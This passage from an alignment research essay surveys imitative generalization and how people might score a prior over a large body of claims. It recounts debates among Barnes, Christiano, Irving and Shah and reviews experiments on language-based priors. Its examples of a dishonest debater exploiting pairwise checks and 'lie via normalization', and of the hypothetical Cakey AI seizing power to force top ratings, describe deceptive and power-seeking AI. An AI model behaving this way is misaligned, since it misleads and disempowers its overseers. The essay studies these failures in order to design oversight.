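Barnes described the hardest part of the problem to Filan using another candidate for z, an instruction to copy the output of a big neural network. This z fits D extremely well. But on D′, people following it would report whatever the network produced, so the network's prior would again decide how to generalize. People therefore have to find this z implausible enough for another candidate to win. If the network has any further structure that people could understand, a z that reveals it should beat "just trust this big black box". Barnes thought this seemed achievable but was very confused about how to represent z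 so that it could happen.

A readable z must fit the data almost exactly as well as the opaque network does before the prior can decide between them. Suppose the network gives each correct answer in D a probability of 0.99, while a readable z leads people to give it 0.98. Over a million answers, that difference favours the network by a factor of more than 10⁴⁴⁰⁰. No one's judgement of what is plausible could reasonably outweigh that. The need for such a close fit is one reason to prefer a labelled network, which can make the same predictions as the unlabelled one while explaining more.

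### Christiano's later view

About a year after his original post, Christiano told jon_crescent that he now expected z* to be roughly as large as the network's weights. The weights already condense what the network learned from D, and z only has to perform as well as they do. In 2020 he had imagined a z much larger than any network, which a model would produce piece by piece. He had since moved away from that idea, partly because of obfuscated arguments.

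A smaller z also had a problem, since a competitive z would have to look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network". Christiano worried that finding a usable one might just be the original problem in another form. To make progress, he assumed that people had plenty of time to study z in detail, and postponed the question of what to do when they don't. This is a large assumption, because just reading 100 billion weights at one per second would take about 3,200 years.

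*Notes on Learning the Prior* reports that Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, reached a similar view in 2022 and called "Z-is-weights" a likely endpoint. Becker-Kahn suggested that imitative generalization might then reduce to a version of Microscope AI.

Christiano added in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (June 2021) that people would sometimes need neural networks to translate between a model's internal representations and human language. This brings back many difficulties of the naive strategy, because the translator may learn the instrumental policy instead of translating faithfully. Christiano still thought something like imitative generalization was necessary, but he expected a working method to have more in common with the naive strategy than he had at first.

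### Opaque instructions for baking a cake

Later that year, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) made imitative generalization part of a larger plan. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. A thief could tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after the theft. The owner therefore needs to learn what the AI has worked out about the room itself.

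The report tests each proposed solution by looking for a case where it fails. One proposal is to give people AI assistants that speed up scientific research, so that human understanding keeps pace with the AI's. But gradient descent may acquire some knowledge far more efficiently than research can. For example, training a future AlphaFold might take much less compute than training a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The next proposal, imitative generalization, instead searches directly for the change to people's understanding of the world that most improves their predictions.

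It fails if the best picture has no place for familiar things, for example because it describes only atoms or uses concepts that people don't have. People who adopted this picture could predict the camera's images but couldn't say whether the diamond was still there. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the program that simulates our universe. People might recognize which parts of the program correspond to everyday objects, perhaps within a few years. But Christiano and colleagues wanted a procedure that would work for any such picture, and they did not have one.

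They illustrate the larger plan with an AI called Cakey, which developers train to bake delicious cakes. Once it is clever enough, Cakey seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes top marks. To get the skill without the danger, developers would proceed in four steps:

1. Use imitative generalization and amplification to find instructions with which people, helped by AI, could bake equally delicious cakes.
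2. Connect whatever model of the world the instructions rely on to things that people care about, such as whether anyone is alive.
3. Have people use this knowledge to score possible futures, giving priority to keeping humans safe and leaving options open.
4. Train a new AI on those scores.

Christiano and colleagues thought that the second step contained much of the plan's difficulty. The first step could succeed with an instruction such as "Run this physics simulation, it's great", which is another form of "trust this network". People who followed it would bake excellent cakes but would not learn whether a plan to get more sugar would kill anyone. The third step needs only plain facts of that kind, so most of the work is getting them out of the simulation.

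The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, has also pursued a different use of a network's weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes trying to estimate quantities such as the probability of catastrophic failure directly from the weights. Developers could use such an estimate to recognize a dangerous network, but it would not give people the knowledge they need to label D′.

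## Whether people can judge how plausible a large body of claims is

The objective includes log Prior(z), so someone has to score the plausibility of z as a whole. A commenter on Barnes's post doubted that people could do this, arguing that they assign poor priors even to relatively simple statements and that this is the main reason we need science. A long z is a conjunction of many big claims about the world, and the commenter had no idea how to assign a prior to that, even in theory. Scoring the parts separately and combining the scores wouldn't work, because the parts may interact in arbitrarily complicated ways.

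Barnes agreed that people aren't necessarily good at assigning priors, but replied that we have no way to get a better prior than the best one an AI-assisted person can give. If assisted people thought a neural network's prior was better than their own, they could use that instead. Barnes also thought that science mostly improves the likelihood, by collecting data, and that scientists still rely on a prior that favours simple and elegant theories.

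This reply assumes that assisted people can tell when another prior is better than theirs. That is a strong assumption when the other prior is a neural network's, because nobody has written it down and people can observe it mainly through how the network generalizes.

Barnes pointed out that people judging conjunctions only have to compare candidates, deciding with AI help whether a change to z makes it more or less plausible, but was unsure how much of an obstacle would remain.

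Even a comparison depends on the whole of z. Suppose the change adds a statement s. By the definition of conditional probability,

Prior(z and s) / Prior(z) = P(s | z)

so the right answer depends on how likely s is given everything z already contains. If z already makes the same claim in other words, adding s costs almost nothing. If s contradicts something on a distant page, adding it should sink z.

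Christiano had hoped that debate or amplification would supply the prior for a z too large to read. In 2020 he called this only a slight addition to what those methods already had to do. Barnes described such a debate to Filan, in which one debater points to a part of z and argues that it is unreasonable and should lower the score. Geoffrey Irving asked how the judge would turn objections like this into a score for all of z.

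### A hundred ways to describe a husky

Irving wrote down his doubts in January 2021, while working on safety at DeepMind. Hubinger published them in 2022 as *Learning the smooth prior*, together with an exchange between Irving and Shah. Irving assumed that z would be a network that produces statements on request, likely with a probability attached to each. He thought people could plausibly assign a probability to one statement about huskies, but that "stitching this together seems rough".

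His example has several versions of one claim, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "a husky is a big, fluffy dog that's very similar to a wolf", and one unrelated claim, that tomatoes are usually red. Each has a probability of about 0.9. The husky statements are true or false together, so the probability that all of them are true is still about 0.9. Adding the tomato claim lowers it to about 0.81.

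Now suppose z contains 100 paraphrases of the husky claim. The joint probability with the tomato claim is still about 0.81, but someone who treated all 101 statements as independent would calculate 0.9¹⁰¹, or about 0.00002. The objective uses natural logarithms, so this mistake would change the value from −0.2 to −10.6. In the earlier dog example, each picture of a husky on grass added about 2.9 to the advantage of the correct description, so the mistake would cancel the evidence from three such pictures.

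The opposite mistake is just as large. If a hundred unrelated claims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.00003. A judge who mistook them for paraphrases of a single claim would assign them a joint probability of 0.9, and z could fill up with speculation without penalty.

We could avoid double counting by sorting the statements into groups that mean the same thing, counting each group once and multiplying across groups, but only if the groups have clear boundaries. Irving's "interpolation problem" is that they may not. A network that generates statements typically turns points in a continuous space into sentences, and a path of small steps through that space leads from the husky statement to the tomato statement. Each statement on the path is closely related to its neighbours, even though the two at the ends are unrelated. Wherever we draw a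 boundary, the statements on either side are near-duplicates, so multiplying across it counts the same claim twice. We also can't assume that each statement depends on only a few others, because smaller steps produce more related statements.

Becker-Kahn thought this picture plausible but noted that real networks are messier. There are only finitely many grammatical sentences of a given length, so the steps can't shrink forever. Neighbouring points also sometimes produce a sentence and its opposite, such as "I can't do it" and "I can do it". If z included both statements, z would have probability zero, which is one reason to attach a probability to each statement.

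Even with an orderly path, people would have to tell a probability of 99% from one of 99.9%, which few could do by intuition. Suppose a path has 100 statements, the first has a probability of 0.9, and each later one depends only on the one before it. If each later statement is 99.9% likely given its predecessor, the probability that all 100 are true is about 0.81. If people judge each to be 99% likely instead, their estimate for all 100 falls to 0.33.

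### Judging a few statements at a time

Irving thought that people cope with such problems by framing an argument around a few statements whose connections they can think through. He hoped that something similar could work for z. This would require what he called the n-way assumption, which is that p(z) can be computed from the joint probabilities of all sets of n statements, for some small n. Some mathematical objects have this property. A Wiener process, the continuous version of a random walk, is fully determined by the joint probabilities of its values at any two times.

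The assumption isn't true in general. Becker-Kahn gave a counterexample using a fair four-sided die, where A is the event that the die shows 1 or 2, and B is the event that it shows 1 or 3. Whether C is "2 or 3" or just "1", every pair of events has a joint probability of 1/4. But the probability that all three happen is 0 in the first case and 1/4 in the second.

A judge could tell these two cases apart by asking about C alone, which has a probability of 1/2 in the first and 1/4 in the second. A small change removes that clue. Let the second version of C be "1 or 4":

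| | C = {2, 3} | C = {1, 4} |
|---|---|---|
| Each event alone | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each pair | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 1/4 |

Every pair also looks independent, since 1/4 is 1/2 times 1/2. A judge who therefore multiplied all three probabilities would get 1/8, which is wrong in both cases.

The same pattern can occur in ordinary statements. Suppose Ann and Bob each independently had an even chance of attending a meeting. A candidate z consists of the statements that Ann attended, that Bob attended, and that exactly one of them did. These contradict each other, so the prior of z should be zero. But a dishonest debater can claim that it is 1/4 and invite the judge to check any two of the statements. Each pair is consistent and has a probability of 1/4, just as it would if the third statement were "both attended or neither did", so the judge cannot detect the lie by checking only one or two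 statements.

An honest debater would win this case by showing the judge the three sentences together, but that stops working when there are too many statements to consider at once. For example, z could state that each of n coin tosses landed heads, and also whether the total number of heads was odd or even. Any n of these n + 1 statements are independent, but all of them together are either contradictory or twice as likely as independence would suggest. So however many statements a judge can consider at once, some contradictions only appear when one more is included.

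Irving also worried about errors in the other direction. A debater could pick statements that seem independent but aren't, and use them to argue that a good z is very improbable. He compared this to lying with statistics.

### Shah's debate about the prior

Shah didn't see why an ordinary debate couldn't settle the prior. In his sketch, one debater says P(z) is 10⁻³⁰, which is 10⁻¹³ for the first half times 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other says P(z) is 10⁻²⁴, because the probability of the second half given the first is 10⁻¹¹. They keep dividing the part they disagree about until they reach a single sentence, such as "a husky is a type of dog". One debater then says that its probability is 0.99 and that nothing else in z materially changes this.

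Irving answered that the sketch takes the disputed n-way assumption for granted. The AI systems do the dividing, and a person sees only one or two statements at the end. If those small judgments are enough to reconstruct p(z), then p(z) must be computable from small sets of statements.

Shah conceded that a person can't immediately judge one sentence given all the others, so the debate would have to continue from there. But he argued that both debaters could then quote the rest of z, just as debaters often quote a large outside source. He asked whether ordinary debate would also be impossible if this kind was. Irving replied that debate may work for some questions and fail for others. Neither knew what the transcripts would look like, and Irving took this as evidence that a workable protocol may not exist, or at least would take work to find.

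The division into halves is sound because it only applies the definition of conditional probability. The only difficulty is the last claim, that nothing else in z matters. In the meeting example, learning that Ann attended doesn't change the probability that exactly one of Ann and Bob did, and neither does learning that Bob attended. Learning both reduces it to zero. A debater could therefore go through z one statement at a time and truthfully say that each makes no difference, even when the statements together do make a difference.

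Shah expected that if the assumption was only approximately true, a sufficiently intelligent AI would eventually find deceptive arguments in the gap. He saw three ways to deal with this:

1. Show that no such arguments exist, or find a way to block them.
2. Show that they do no harm, perhaps because a slightly wrong prior doesn't matter in practice.
3. Increase n as the AI systems become more intelligent, so that they are always unlikely to find one.

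Irving chose either a softened version of the first option or a fourth, that he wasn't sure the scheme worked. He argued that an assumption can be slightly false without being exploitable, even by a very clever agent. For example, computers round off numbers, but for some calculations mathematicians can prove a limit on the resulting error, and no agent, however intelligent, can find an input that exceeds it. Similarly, a fixed safety margin might cover the failures of the n-way assumption however capable the AI became.

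The comparison shows that such a margin is possible in principle. But engineers can trust the rounding bound because it has been proved, and nobody has proved a similar bound for human judgments about z. Irving himself said that people would have to understand how the assumption fails before they could choose the margin. Becker-Kahn proposed research to classify the patterns of dependence that defeat the assumption, then either prevent arguments that use them or prove that every such argument has a much simpler rebuttal.

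Irving also didn't expect every question to have an answer. Christiano hoped that debate or amplification could reproduce essentially all of a network's reasoning. Irving doubted this was practical. He wanted a way to set aside questions that people can't resolve and admit uncertainty about them, and he hoped enough other questions would remain. In a later comment on Becker-Kahn's notes, he added that if the margin proved too small, developers would need something like a solution to eliciting latent knowledge to restrict a model to acting on knowledge people can interpret.

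### Consistency from one debate to the next

Irving began his notes expecting the best version of the scheme to reduce to debate with cross-examination, in which a debater can question separate copies of its opponent that can't coordinate their answers. By the end he no longer quite believed this, because scoring z as a whole could reveal a kind of inconsistency that separate debates would not.

Irving took an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, though he didn't vouch for the economics. Suppose that government stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic, meaning that it responds strongly to prices, and that a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply is inelastic. One person asks an AI about stimulus, and it recommends stimulus because supply is elastic. Someone else asks about the minimum wage, and it recommends an increase because supply is inelastic. The two questions are debated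 separately, and each answer holds up in its own debate. If both questions came up in the same debate, cross-examination could trace the answers back to elasticity and expose the contradiction.

Irving called a more general version "lie via normalization". Suppose a ship sank somewhere on a circle around an island, and an AI is asked about one degree of the circle at a time. Each time, it gives a 5% probability that the wreck is there. No single answer is absurd, but over 360 degrees they add up to 1,800% instead of 100%. This error can be found without checking every degree, by multiplying the average of a few random answers by 360. Irving thought that the scheme, if it worked at all, would have to include such an estimate, and could lower the answers when the total was too high. He left the details open.

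Hubinger suggested getting much the same benefit within debate by letting a debater point out that its opponent, if asked a different question, would have given an answer inconsistent with its present one. He called this "cross-examination of the zeroth debater", because it questions the model as it was before it was given the current question. This would catch the elasticity case without z. Hubinger acknowledged that the related proposals he discussed can't correct an inconsistency spread over too many statements to show to a person. Those proposals assume that a short summary always exists, which is very close to the n-way assumption.

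Random sampling has a similar limit. It works in the ship example because every answer is a little too high. If z contained a million statements and its only fault were a contradiction among twelve of them, a random sample would almost never include all twelve.

### Experiments with hypotheses in words

Researchers have tested human-like priors over hypotheses written in words, though on a small scale and mostly to understand how people learn. In 2023, Ellis used two sets of human data and language models that are now long out of date. In the first set, eight people saw a few numbers from a hidden concept, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and rated how likely other numbers were to belong. A language model proposed up to 100 concepts, and Ellis compared two priors for weighting them. One prior was the probability that a pretrained language model gave to a concept's wording. The other represented the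 content of each sentence as 384 numbers, with weights learned from human ratings. With the learned prior, the method explained about 95% of the variation in ratings that Ellis had not used for training.

The second set covered 112 logical concepts, such as "the largest blue shape", and about 1,600 people. The method explained 81% of the variation in their answers and came within 3% of their accuracy. The learned prior was critical here, because the pretrained one was highly sensitive to syntax and couldn't learn to attend to meaning. That would be a serious fault in a judge faced with a hundred paraphrases. Ellis also found that tuning the prior for accuracy alone could make the method slightly better than people at the task but a worse model of them. This bears on Barnes's first reply, because even for coloured shapes the prior that best matched people wasn't the most accurate one, and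 the correct answers revealed the difference.

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) extended this work. Each hypothesis pairs an English description with a program, and the prior favours short descriptions. On 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers, the method matched people's average accuracy better with five proposals at a time than an earlier specialized system did with 500,000.

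It also reproduced people's sensitivity to order. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on "numbers around 30", and keep that answer even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end, they tend to settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in either order, and so would the computer that adds up the evidence from D. But people still have to judge z itself, and their judgment might depend on which part of it they read first.

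*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) found a similar fit between people's judgments and Bayesian reasoning. In three experiments, probabilistic models built automatically from language matched people's answers about as closely as people matched each other's.

*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) takes the prior from a language model instead of from people. A user describes a problem in plain words, and the language model writes many candidate statistical models. A candidate's prior is how often the language model writes it. The method then weights each candidate by how well it explains the data. In one test, it had rained on 8 of 22 days, including the last three, and the user wanted a forecast for the next day. An unweighted average of the candidates gave a 57% chance of rain. The weighted average was 79%, and it came almost entirely from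 one candidate that allowed for patterns over several days.

After 14 heads in 20 tosses, the estimate of a coin's bias depended on whether the user described the coin as new from the mint or visibly bent. But a network's tendencies still determine which hypotheses are plausible, which is close to the reverse of what Christiano wanted.

This concentration on one candidate is common. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) generated 250 candidate programs for each of three tasks, predicting losses from hurricanes, floods and wildfires in US counties. With only 20 counties as data, Domke's weighting put at least 99.8% of the weight on a single candidate each time. Bhide and colleagues then chose the weights by how well the mixture predicted each county when they left it out. This spread the weight over two or three candidates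 and predicted new counties about as well as Domke's weighting did. The near-total weight on one candidate was therefore not evidence that it was right, or even clearly better than the others. A search for z* over billions of examples could also put nearly all the weight on one candidate, even if none of the candidates were a true account of the world.

None of these experiments tests a large z or one chosen by a capable optimizer. Each hypothesis is a sentence or a short program that can be scored in one piece, so the experiments never require combining hundreds of partly overlapping claims. The language models only suggested candidates, and nothing rewarded them for finding text that the prior would overrate. A search for the highest-scoring z would reward such text, and a prior based on 384 numbers per sentence would probably be easy to exploit. The fresh human judgments in Barnes's procedure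 would correct errors that people can see, but people would again miss a contradiction spread over more statements than they can consider at once.
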